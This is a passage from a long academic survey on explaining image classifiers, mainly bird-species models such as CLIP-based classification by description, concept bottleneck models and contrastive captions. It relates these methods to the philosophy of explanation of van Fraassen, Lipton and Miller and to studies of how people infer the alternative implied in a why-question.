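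But the test compares features with species, not with what the classifier did, so a feature can pass it without having affected the output. Descriptions therefore explain decisions only in a system where the described features produce the label.

### Classification by description

*Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022) proposed such a system. It builds on CLIP, a 2021 vision-language model that turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists agree. CLIP usually classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class and choosing the closest, so the user has only that name to read.

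Menon and Vondrick instead asked GPT-3, an early large language model, which features are useful for distinguishing each category in a photo. They call each item on the resulting list a descriptor. Their system scores a class $c$ for an image $x$ by averaging over the $n$ descriptors $d_1,\dots,d_n$ on the class's list:

$$\text{score}(c,x)=\frac{\phi(d_1,x)+\phi(d_2,x)+\dots+\phi(d_n,x)}{n}$$

Here $\phi(d_i,x)$ is CLIP's measure of how well descriptor $d_i$ matches the image. The system outputs the class with the highest score. As an invented example, suppose the western grebe's descriptors are "long white neck", "red eye" and "black cap", with scores of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, which average 0.28. If the albatross's descriptors are "white neck", "long narrow wings" and "hooked bill", with scores of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.21, which average 0.23, the system answers "western grebe". A user who reads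 the scores can see that the white neck did not separate the two birds and that the other features did.

Menon and Vondrick call this model "explainable by construction". The list serves as a definition and the scores as a description of this picture, so the model has both halves of the covering-law argument. The system also adds up these scores to reach its answer, which seems to rule out the problem of the Tuesday and the wand.

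They have some evidence that the descriptors affect the classification. Wordle, an online word game, became popular after CLIP was trained. With descriptors alone, their system placed all the test pictures of the game among its ten best matches for that category, while CLIP given only the name placed none there. GPT-3's list for "wedding" described the groom as wearing a tuxedo. When they added other clothing, such as a kimono or a dashiki, the system recognised weddings from other cultures more accurately.

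The gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. With one version of CLIP, accuracy rose from 58.46% to 62.97% on ImageNet, but only from 51.95% to 52.57% on CUB. In these tests every descriptor also contained the name of the class, as in "western grebe, which has a red eye". Menon and Vondrick included the name because the meaning of a descriptor can depend on the class, as a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". But including it makes it unclear whether the score comes from the feature or the name.

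### Random words in place of features

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this by keeping the class names and replacing the features with random words or characters, as in "western grebe, which has foot loud". They also gave each class the complete list of another class's features.

| Text compared with the image | Accuracy on CUB | Average over eight datasets |
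|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 51.28% | 57.34% |
| Class name with GPT-3's features | 52.47% | 58.56% |
| Class name with random words and characters | 52.38% | 58.57% |
| Class name with another class's features | 52.52% | 55.03% |

Nonsense endings helped as much as real features did. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to averaging, and a simplified model shows how this could work. Suppose the score for one wording is $m+e$, where $m$ is how well the image matches the class name and $e$ is the error due to that wording. If the errors of $n$ wordings are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Averaging the scores for thirty nonsense endings therefore gives a steadier estimate of $m$ than one wording does. In practice the errors are not independent, because every wording contains the same name, and Roth and colleagues found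 that very large numbers of endings bring little further benefit.

They tested this account by having the system use only the score of the best-matching feature on each list, which should work well if the features themselves carry the useful information. Instead, average accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% for names alone.

The features sometimes do have an effect. Swapping the lists cut average accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, with a large loss on satellite images. GPT-3's features changed more individual predictions than random words did, some for the better and some for the worse. On birds, however, the swap made no measurable difference. The system would have been right about as often if the western grebe's list had described a sparrow, so the list is not a trustworthy account of why it answered "western grebe".

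### Taking the name away

Without the class names, the score depends on the features alone. In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) removed the names on CUB, using the same version of CLIP. Accuracy with short features in the style of Menon and Vondrick fell from 51.5% to 3.7%. Longer, more free-form descriptions reached 15.1% without names, compared with 52.9% with them.

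One cause is that CLIP often fails to identify the features. Baron and colleagues tested whether it could choose the right description of a bird's part from six options, such as red, green or purple wings. It was right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. GPT-4 with vision chose the right colour 72% of the time and the right shape 81% of the time. The weakness is therefore in CLIP and similar models, and classifying by description might work better with a model that identifies features accurately.

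The lists are also at fault, because the language model that writes them is given only the name of the class, not the pictures. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, give the example of strawberries. A language model describes them as red. This definition is sound for the class, but in a version of ImageNet made up of sketches, every strawberry is a colourless line drawing, so "red" counts against the correct answer.

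On ordinary ImageNet pictures, Gare and colleagues found that removing the class names cut accuracy from 59.5% to 15.5%. They then used CLIP's responses to training pictures to choose five features for each class. This raised accuracy to 19.4% with the same pool of features and to 23.8% with a larger pool. Removing the limit of five raised accuracy to 45.5%, but each class then had a weighted list of every feature in the pool, which no user could read as an explanation.

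### Selecting descriptions that separate the likeliest classes

In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) kept the lists of descriptions short by choosing a new list for each picture. Their system uses the class name once, in a plain prompt, and leaves it out of all the other descriptions, so any improvement cannot come from averaging many versions of the name.

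The system first uses the names to find a few likely classes, such as western grebe, horned grebe and Laysan albatross. It then looks up how strongly CLIP matches each description to each class on average, using a table made in advance from labelled training pictures. For each candidate class, it subtracts the other candidates' figures from that class's own, discards the negative differences, and keeps the descriptions with the largest average difference.

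Suppose that "long neck" has an average match of 0.30 with western grebes, 0.24 with albatrosses and 0.25 with horned grebes. The differences are 0.06 and 0.05, and their average is 0.055. For "red eye", suppose the matches are 0.29, 0.22 and 0.29. The differences are then 0.07 and 0, and their average is 0.035. "Has feathers" would match all three equally and score 0. The system would rank "long neck" above "red eye" because a red eye does not distinguish western grebes from horned grebes. Ma and colleagues similarly note that "sailing through the air" can separate an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" cannot.

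The final score for each candidate is proportional to

$$w\,\phi(\text{name},x)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(d_j,x)$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_m$ are the selected descriptions and $w$ sets how much the name counts. On CUB, GPT-3's original lists reached 51.8% in this set-up, barely above the 51.7% for names alone. The selected descriptions reached 53.8%, with at most five for each class. Ma and colleagues report the best result over different values of $w$ for both methods, so the figures are slightly flattering to each.

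This is better evidence that descriptions can contribute something of their own. But the selection also uses labelled pictures, which GPT-3's lists do not. When Ma and colleagues applied it to a pool called "Random" in their table, it still reached 52.3%, so about a quarter of the two-point gain may have little to do with what the descriptions mean.

When $w$ was set to zero, so that the name no longer counted in the final score, the gap was more striking. The selected descriptions reached 41.53% on CUB, and the language model's own assignments reached 3.47%. The comparison is probably unfair, because the selected descriptions only had to separate three candidates that the names had already picked out, and it seems that the other descriptions had no such shortlist. Randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.43%, which is close to a blind guess among all 200 species and far below what guessing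 among three good candidates would give.

The selection also depends on what CLIP associates with a species, so the list can include a phrase that describes the bird incorrectly.

### Systems in which the features are supposed to decide

Researchers can also build a system that never receives the class name. Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, trained a classifier on about 290,000 bird photographs. It finds 12 parts of the bird, such as the throat and wings, compares each part with a phrase about that part, and adds up the 12 scores. They then swapped the phrases of different species and tested the classifier on CUB.

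| System | Class name in the text | Accuracy with correct descriptors | Accuracy with swapped descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick | Yes | 53.78% | 52.88% |
| Menon and Vondrick | No | 5.89% | 0.59% |
| PEEB | No | 64.33% | 0.88% |

PEEB's accuracy collapses with the wrong phrases, so the text determines its output. This doesn't prove that "red throat" makes it respond to red throats, because training could teach a network to treat a phrase as a code for a species. One example suggests that the phrases' meaning matters. PEEB labelled an eastern bluebird, a species missing from its list, as an indigo bunting. Pham and colleagues then added a new class by copying the bunting's phrases and changing only those for the throat and wings to fit a bluebird. With this class added, PEEB labelled the bird correctly.

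Researchers who work on concept bottleneck models have had the same worry about codes. These systems first score a set of named features, called concepts, and then compute the class from those scores alone. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that several recent designs keep over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet when the concepts are random strings or terms from Roman law.

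This happens because these designs compute the concept scores as $W_c f(x)$ and the class scores as $W_f W_c f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the network's summary of the image and $W_c$ and $W_f$ are tables of learned weights. The product $W_f W_c$ is also a table of weights, so the system can learn to classify directly from the image summary, whatever names the concepts have. Tapli and colleagues calculated the concept scores with an added non-linear step, which prevents the two tables from merging. Irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The researchers still call for further work on whether their models pass other information through the concept scores.

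This problem, known as leakage, can arise even when a system recognises every concept correctly. Suppose that a "red eye" score is 0.93 for western grebes and 0.97 for horned grebes. Both scores correctly indicate a red eye, but the next stage can also use the difference between them to identify the species. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each score to contain all the information about its concept but does not stop it from containing other information. They propose penalising a score for containing any information about the image that the concept does not determine. Even *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which is more favourable to leakage, accepts that predicting concepts accurately does not guarantee an effective bottleneck.

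*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a direct test of whether a system decides by the named features. The researchers replace all of the system's concept scores with the correct values and measure its accuracy again. If the system uses those features, correcting its mistakes about them should improve its accuracy. Accuracy did rise for three designs, including the new one that the paper proposes. It fell sharply for Label-Free CBM, which takes its concepts from a language model, because its final stage had relied on the exact values of the scores to predict the class.

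## The view that an explanation must say why this class and not another

Ma and colleagues selected descriptions that distinguish the most likely species from one another. On the contrastive view, every good explanation of a label has to do something similar, because someone who asks why a photograph has the label "western grebe" wants to know why it has that label rather than another. In "Why P rather than Q?", P is the fact and Q is the foil, the alternative that did not occur. Two people who ask about the same photograph may have different foils in mind, so a true sentence about the bird can explain the label to one but not the other.

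### The three parts of a why-question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argues that the same words can express different questions. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam was the one who ate it, why he chose an apple over another fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't give the apple back, but not why he preferred it to a pear.

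Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by three things:

- The topic is the statement that the answer has to explain.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives, which includes the topic.
- The relevance relation determines what kind of fact counts as a reason, such as an earlier event, a motive or a function.

The answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and A is the reason. Anyone who gives this answer is committed to P and A being true and every other member of X being false.

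Suppose that, in the running example, the topic is that the bird is a western grebe, the contrast class is the three species with invented figures, and the relevance relation admits only visible evidence of species. The answer is then a justification. If the topic is instead that the system output "western grebe", and only events inside the system count as relevant, the answer is a causal account. The contrastive view therefore allows both justifications and causal accounts, but requires either one to address why this class and not another.

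The contrast class helps with the dispute between Scriven and Hempel over whether syphilis explains paresis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when her other sons do not, his syphilis answers her question. But suppose someone hears that everyone in the son's country club has had untreated syphilis, and then asks why he has paresis. The alternatives are now the other members, who have also had syphilis, so his syphilis doesn't explain why he has paresis and they don't. Van Fraassen thinks the example seems puzzling because people don't notice that the contrast class has changed.

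Van Fraassen uses the relevance relation to deal with the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. In his story, the owner of a tower explains its shadow to a guest by the tower's height. A maid later tells the guest that the owner killed a woman he loved, and made the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In her account, the shadow helps to explain the height, but only because the owner wanted that shadow before he built the tower. Nothing similar connects a bird's red eye to its being a grebe.

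Van Fraassen's questioner already accepts that the topic is true, whereas someone asking one of Hempel's reason-seeking questions does not. The same test of an answer can still apply to both kinds of question. To judge how well an answer favours the topic, van Fraassen sets aside the knowledge that the topic is true, because otherwise its probability would be 1 with or without the answer. He admits that he can say little about which other background knowledge to keep.

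### How strongly a feature favours one label

Van Fraassen requires a good answer to favour the topic over its alternatives, but he offers no exact formula. One standard measure that suits the purpose is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of one species that has a feature divided by the share of another species that has it. The invented figures give these ratios:

| Feature | Western grebe against Laysan albatross | Western grebe against horned grebe |
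|---|---|---|
| White neck | 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 | 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 |
| Red eye | 0.90 / 0.02 = 45 | 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Long neck | 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 | 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 |

A ratio of 1 means that the feature favours neither class. The red eye favours the western grebe over the albatross by 45 to 1, but very slightly favours the horned grebe over the western grebe. The white neck doesn't help distinguish the western grebe from the albatross, but favours it over the horned grebe by 9.5 to 1. "Because it has a red eye" therefore explains why the label is not "Laysan albatross" but not why it isn't "horned grebe", although the sentence is true in both cases.

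The ratio also separates the evidence in the picture from how common each species is. The odds after seeing a feature are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. If a collection contains ten albatrosses for every western grebe, the odds that a bird is a grebe start at 1 to 10. Seeing the red eye raises them to 4.5 to 1.

This separation matters because of a weakness in an earlier proposal by Bengt Hannson, who counts an answer as good if it leaves the topic more probable than the average member of the contrast class. Van Fraassen objects that this test would accept "he took vitamin C" as the reason someone recovered from a cold, since recovery is nearly certain with the vitamin, even if it is just as certain without it. The answer would fail a test based on the likelihood ratio, which would be 1, and it would also fail Salmon's test of relevance.

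The best feature to mention also depends on whether the questioner has one alternative in mind or several. The red eye is the best single feature against the albatross, and the white neck is the best against the horned grebe. For someone considering both birds, the long neck is better than either of those features, because it favours the western grebe by at least 4.75 to 1 against each alternative. Van Fraassen suggests looking at the topic's lowest odds against any alternative and at how many alternatives have those odds, which leads to the same choice.

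Hendricks and colleagues defined class relevance in 2016 with every other species as the contrast class. A sentence that scores well on that measure may still be a poor answer for someone wondering about one particular bird.

An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possibilities, ten of which have a probability of 0.099 each, while the rest share the remaining 0.01. The topic is one of the ten. The answer lowers its probability to 0.090 and puts every other possibility at about 0.001. The topic is now about 99 times as likely as any of the others, when before it was only as likely as nine of them. Hempel's requirement that an explanation make its conclusion highly probable would exclude this answer.

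A further test is whether one answer makes another irrelevant. In an example van Fraassen takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. Admission rates within each department are about equal. "She applied to the history department" is therefore a better answer than "she is a woman", which adds nothing once the department is known. Similarly, a lake in the background of a photograph could favour "western grebe" over "Laysan albatross" but add nothing for someone who can see the bird clearly.

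### Lipton's difference condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton asked why people accept only some of an event's many causes as its explanation. His *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in another year, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than another country.

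Lipton's difference condition requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite both a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the case of not-Q. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, but only if Jones did not have syphilis.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker condition, that the explanation cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis said that he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton asks what would follow if Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. In the bird example, the white neck is like an invitation from both universities, because albatrosses have it too.

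The philosopher Temple doubted that contrastive questions need a theory of their own. He argued that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", so one can explain P and then point out that P rules out Q. This view seems natural for classifiers that output a single label, since that label rules out the others. Lipton replied that the foil, Q, would then make no difference, because whatever explained P rather than one incompatible alternative would explain P rather than any other. But if Johnson runs unusually well at high altitude, the altitude of a race may explain why he won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist.

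Lipton leaves several problems open. He does not define a "corresponding" event. Some restriction is clearly necessary, because Cambridge not inviting Lewis has no bearing on the choice between Monash and Oxford. Two cases also usually differ in several ways, and those differences may have opposing effects. For example, a photograph of a grebe and one of an albatross differ in the eye, the bill, the background and the light.

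The condition is also easiest to apply to two actual cases, such as Smith and Jones, but a person who asks about a label may have only one photograph. Lipton suggests that the second case often stands in for a comparison that nobody can make. A doctor would ideally compare Smith with a Smith without paresis, and Jones is the nearest substitute. Investigators of a classifier can make a closer comparison by recolouring the bird's eye in the photograph and running the same system again.

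### Miller's version for classifiers

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) restates Lipton's condition using a structural causal model, which consists of variables and functions that calculate some variables from others. Changing one variable and recalculating the rest shows what would have happened if that variable had been different.

Miller returns to the imaginary classifier of insects and spiders from his earlier survey. It outputs "bee" for an animal with six legs, a stinger, five compound eyes and four wings, and "fly" for one with six legs, no stinger, five compound eyes and two wings. It outputs "unknown" for any combination not in its table. Changing any of the bee's features would change the output, so each feature is a cause of the output "bee". A full list of causes includes the six legs, but these do not help someone who expected "fly", because a fly also has six legs.

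Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of sets of values for the same variables. The first set contains actual values, which must be at least part of a cause of the fact. The second contains values that must be at least part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The foil must not have occurred. Each variable must have different values in the two sets, which is Lipton's difference condition, and the pair must include as many variables as these rules permit. For "bee rather than fly", the pair includes a stinger instead of none and four wings instead of two, but excludes the legs and eyes because they are the same in both.

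Miller proves that the output changes to the foil if all the differing variables are set to the foil's values. Removing the bee's stinger and two of its wings would make the classifier output "fly". Removing only the stinger would make it output "unknown", so neither difference is sufficient alone. Still, Miller thinks "because it has four wings instead of two" is a satisfactory answer, and that someone could give it without knowing anything else about the animal. This supports Lipton against Temple, since a full explanation of "bee and not fly" would also require the other causes.

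An explanation must also give the listener new information. Miller gives the example of a spider with only seven visible legs, which the classifier labels "unknown". To a user who doesn't know the number of legs, "it has seven legs, and a spider needs eight" explains why the label was not "spider".

Miller distinguishes asking why a system gave a picture one label and not another from asking about two actual cases, such as why it labelled one picture "bee" and another "fly". The two cases can also be the same picture before and after an update to the system. The explanation may then have to cite a change in the system's functions, because the picture has not changed.

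The bird example fits the model if a simple classifier outputs a name only for an exact combination of features. Suppose a western grebe has all three features, an albatross has only the white neck, and a horned grebe has only the red eye. The contrastive cause is the red eye and long neck when the foil is the albatross, and the white neck and long neck when the foil is the horned grebe. These are the features with likelihood ratios well above 1. Unlike Miller's pairs, however, the ratios describe birds rather than what determines the classifier's output. Miller also assumes that the explainer knows the whole causal model. For a network with millions of weights, someone would first have to find variables that a person could recognise.

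In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) take two cases and look for three statements, one true of the first case, one true of the second, and one true of both. Miller's pairs leave out the shared statement. Each case's own statement and the shared one must together guarantee that case's label, and the three statements must be as short as possible. With the simple bird classifier, the grebe's statement is "red eye and long neck", the albatross's is "neither a red eye nor a long neck", and the shared statement is "white neck".

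The white neck doesn't separate these two birds, but the label doesn't follow without it. Geibinger and colleagues make the same point about a cat and a dog, where "cannot fly" may belong in the shared statement because it separates both animals from crows. Their scheme therefore combines a contrast with a derivation of the kind Hempel wanted. Such explanations are hard to compute. They prove that, even when every feature is either true or false, finding one belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP-complete problems.

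### Captions written against another species

A year after Hendricks and colleagues' first system, Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017) built one that takes the foil as an input. The system in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* is meant to produce a sentence explaining why a bird belongs to a target species and not to a similar one, which they call the distractor. This objective directly expresses the contrastive view.

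From the ordinary CUB captions they trained a generator, which they call the speaker, to estimate $p(s\mid c,I)$, the probability of a sentence $s$ given a class $c$ and an image $I$. They then measured how well a sentence separates the target class $c_t$ from the distractor $c_d$ by the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\log\frac{p(s\mid c_t,I)}{p(s\mid c_d,I)}$$

The ratio is high for a sentence that the speaker would be much more likely to produce for the target than for the distractor. Used alone, it would also reward strange sentences that are merely less improbable for the target. The complete objective therefore includes the ordinary probability of the sentence, with a trade-off weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

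$$\lambda\log p(s\mid c_t,I)+(1-\lambda)\log\frac{p(s\mid c_t,I)}{p(s\mid c_d,I)}$$

Expanding the second logarithm and collecting terms gives $\log p(s\mid c_t,I)-(1-\lambda)\log p(s\mid c_d,I)$. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the system can calculate this score one word at a time. At each position, a word scores

$$\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{earlier words},c_t,I)}{p(w\mid\text{earlier words},c_d,I)^{\,1-\lambda}}$$

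The numerator raises the score of words that suit the target, and the denominator lowers the score of words that suit the distractor. After each word, the search keeps a fixed number of the best partial sentences (ten in most of the bird experiments) and extends them.

Some invented probabilities show what the weight does. The target is the western grebe and the distractor is the albatross. The last three columns give the ratio before taking the logarithm.

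| Next word | Probability for grebe | Probability for albatross | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 |
| red | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| purple | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 100 |

At $\lambda=1$ the albatross has no effect, and the system chooses "white", the most likely word in a caption. At 0.5 it chooses "red". At 0 it chooses "purple", which is rarely right for either bird. Vedantam and colleagues observed this kind of failure. Very low weights produced badly formed sentences, and even useful settings sometimes produced repetitions such as "green green green".

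In their examples, the sentence changed with the foil, as the contrastive view requires. For a Tennessee warbler, the system mentioned the white eyebrow when the foil was the mourning warbler, which is also greenish, and the green colour when the foil was the black and white warbler. For a rufous hummingbird, the ordinary caption mentioned a long bill, which many hummingbirds have. When the foil was another hummingbird, the system mentioned the red throat.

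Vedantam and colleagues call their system an "introspective speaker" because the generator evaluates its own sentences, without a separately trained listener. It produces a contrastive justification, not what other papers call an introspective explanation. The researchers say they want to explain the differences between easily confused concepts, not to rationalise a classifier's decisions. The system can work without a classifier, because a person can supply the two class names.

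As with the 2016 reward, its quality depends on which features caption writers mention. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that if the writers describe two species in the same words, the system cannot learn the difference from the captions.

### The CUB-Justify test

To test the system, Vedantam and colleagues needed sentences that people had written to distinguish one class from another. They grouped the 200 CUB species by the last word of the name, such as "hummingbird" or "warbler", and drew each target species and distractor species from the same group. Workers saw one photograph of the target, six of the distractor and a diagram of a bird's parts, and had to describe the target so that nobody would confuse it with the distractor. The researchers removed pairs that workers found too hard to tell apart by sight. The resulting dataset, CUB-Justify, has 3,161 combinations of an image, a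 target and a distractor, with five sentences for each.

They compared systems by CIDEr-D, a version of the phrase-matching score CIDEr, on 2,091 of these combinations. They used the others to choose $\lambda$.

| System | What it uses | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speaker | Image and target | 12.3 |
| Re-ranking of ten sampled sentences | Image, target and distractor | 15.8 |
| Word-by-word search without the image | Target and distractor | 16.1 |
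| Word-by-word search, with the image in both parts | Image, target and distractor | 18.4 |
| Word-by-word search, with the image only in the speaker | Image, target and distractor | 18.5 |

The speaker's caption scored only 12.3, although the same model scored 50.2 against ordinary captions on validation pictures. The scores use different reference sentences, so the size of the gap means little, but the gap does suggest that people mention different things about a bird when they have a foil in mind.

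On this measure, the version given both species but no photograph did better than the one given the photograph but not the foil. But without the image, the model can misdescribe the bird, as the 2016 definition model can. Its output for a green kingfisher included red on the chest, which the photographed bird didn't have, while the best version's output included the bird's green crown.

The difference between 18.5 and 18.4 is within the margin of error. The advantage of the word-by-word search over re-ranking may also be mainly efficiency. With 100 sampled sentences instead of ten, re-ranking reached 18.8, apparently on the validation pictures, though with a lower METEOR score. The researchers asked people to judge sentences in a separate test with everyday photographs, but not the bird sentences, so the evidence here is only that the bird sentences resemble human ones.

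### Features that the bird lacks

A contrast can also rest on a missing feature. Vedantam and colleagues left this to future work, giving the example of a lion that is not a tiger because it has no stripes. Hendricks and colleagues attempted it in 2018 with the phrase critic, their network for checking a sentence against an image.

Their system finds the photograph from the foil's class that looks most like the original and takes the features from that photograph's explanation. It then scores each feature against the original photograph, picks the one that fits worst, and negates it. For example, a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it "does not have a long flat ...", and a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because it lacks "black wings". The system can also produce a conditional, such as that if the bird had been a cormorant, it would have had a long flat bill. The researchers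 show examples of these sentences but do not measure how often the sentences are correct.

Mentioning that a cardinal has no black wings is useful only if the reader is considering a foil, another class of bird that does have them. A cardinal also lacks webbed feet, a blue crest and countless other features, and no caption writer would list them.

In the invented figures, 98% of Laysan albatrosses and 10% of western grebes lack a red eye, so the absence of a red eye favours "Laysan albatross" over "western grebe" by 0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8 to 1. This is strong evidence, but much weaker than the presence of a red eye, which favours the grebe by 45 to 1. The calculation requires that the eye be visible. If the bird's head is under its wing, the photograph shows no red eye whichever species it is, and the ratio is close to 1. A low score from the phrase critic can mean either that the bird lacks the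 feature or that the photograph hides it.

### Contrasts taken from inside a network

More recent methods look for the contrast in the classifier itself, so they answer questions like Miller's *Why crow and not magpie?* in terms of what the network used. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes such a method for a network trained to tell teapots from vases. For a given teapot, the method finds the vase photograph that the network represents most similarly. It then traces each output backwards through the network to calculate how much each of 512 internal units contributed. It treats each unit as a possible concept, such as a spout. The method discards the concepts that matter for both photographs and puts the rest into a fixed sentence of the form "the picture is a teapot instead of a vase because it contains these concepts and does not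 contain those."

This method is more likely than the bird captions to report causes, because it starts from the network's own calculations. But it compares two photographs with different labels. In Miller's terms, it explains why one picture is a teapot while the other is a vase, although its sentence is worded as an explanation of why the first picture is not a vase. Lipton's idea that a second case can stand in for a hypothetical one partly supports this substitution, if the two photographs are otherwise alike.

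The explanations are also long. The researchers divided the concepts, ranked by relevance, into four groups, each with a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation had about 17 concepts in the most relevant group and about 100 in the least relevant. This difference follows largely from how they formed the groups, since it takes fewer large contributions than small ones to make up a quarter of the total, though they conclude from it that more relevant concepts give shorter explanations. Even 17 concepts are many more than the one in "it has a spout", and someone still has to name each unit.

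Turning the picture upside down left most explanations about the same length, but rotating it by 10 degrees changed the length in three of the four groups, and adding random noise changed it in all four. Noise made explanations shorter according to the paper's results but longer according to its discussion, so the direction of that change is uncertain.

### Working out which foil the questioner means

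All of these methods need a foil, and people usually don't state one. For example, when asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton reportedly answered, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them rather than leaving them alone.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer the foil. They recruited 200 people and wrote 15 short vignettes, each with three possible foils. In one, someone asks why Sally opened the window. The questioner might be wondering why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, for example, or why somebody else didn't act.

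About 50 participants chose the alternative, or foil, that they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 judged the same alternatives without being asked about the questioner. One group said what could happen next, before learning what did. Another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third said what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg compared the percentages for all 45 alternatives. The choice of foil correlated at 0.58 with what could happen next, 0.62 with closeness, and 0.82 with what could have happened instead.

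So once people know the outcome, they seem to reconstruct what it would have been reasonable to expect. The evidence is limited, because judgments about what could happen next were closely correlated (0.86) with judgments about what could have happened instead. Participants also chose from ready-made alternatives, and the questions were about everyday actions rather than labels.

If the result extends to labels, it raises a doubt about how researchers choose foils. CUB-Justify pairs species with similar names, the phrase critic looks for a similar photograph, and the teapot method looks for a similar internal representation. In the vignettes, what could have happened instead was a better guide to the intended foil than similarity was. The label with the classifier's second-highest score might be a better guess, since the system nearly gave it. But users who can't see the scores may have expected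 a different label.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, matched the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 vignettes. Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model from Meta, matched it in 12, and two small models matched it in 6 and 5. Guessing would match it in about 5. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing first, so the figures may understate what they can do. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot a why-question may need to state the foil.

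A foil can play a part in an explanation even when it is unstated. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a 2017 study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that is closer to classification. People who were learning categories had to explain why an item belonged to one of them, and their explanations implicitly referred to an alternative category. This implicit foil also affected how well they learned the categories and applied them to new cases.

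A system that cannot identify the foil can still give one explanation that covers several possible foils. With the invented figures, "a white neck and a red eye" favours the western grebe by 45 to 1 over the albatross and by 9 to 1 over the horned grebe, and it is only one phrase longer than the best answer for either foil. With 200 species, the explanation could become very long, and the questioner would have to work out which part mattered.

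### Whether anything could count as a reason

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more basic objection in 1987, arguing that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation, so that "almost anything can explain almost anything". In their main example, as Lloyd and Anderson (1993) describe it in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, the topic is that President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is his dying on other days of that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A true statement about the positions of the planets would then seem to explain the date of his death. If this is acceptable, someone could equally choose a relevance relation on which the photograph shows a western grebe because the photographer took it on a Tuesday.

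Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that this misreads van Fraassen, who does restrict the relevance relation. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", so explanatory relevance depends on context only among the scientifically relevant factors. Astrology is not an accepted science, so he would reject the question about the planets, as Kitcher and Salmon do.

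The remaining dispute is whether "scientifically relevant" means relevant according to accepted theories or relevant in fact. Kitcher and Salmon want a relation that picks out true answers, whatever people believe. Lloyd and Anderson argue that scientists can discover what is objectively relevant only by using their best theories. They accept that a person with no scientific grounds for excluding astrology should not reject the astrological question.

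It is usually reasonable to justify a bird label using accepted knowledge about birds, although that knowledge changes. Before 1985, nobody relying on standard classifications would have had a reason to ask why a bird was a western grebe rather than a Clark's grebe. But accepted knowledge about birds does not show what the network responded to, so it is not enough to explain the system's output.

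## The view that an explanation must report what produced the output

On this view, an explanation must account for the system's decision, so a feature of the input belongs in the explanation only if it helped to produce the output. Suppose a network learned from photographs in which nearly every western grebe was on open water, and it would still label a grebe "western grebe" if its eyes were brown. Saying that the bird has a red eye would then be true but would not explain the label.

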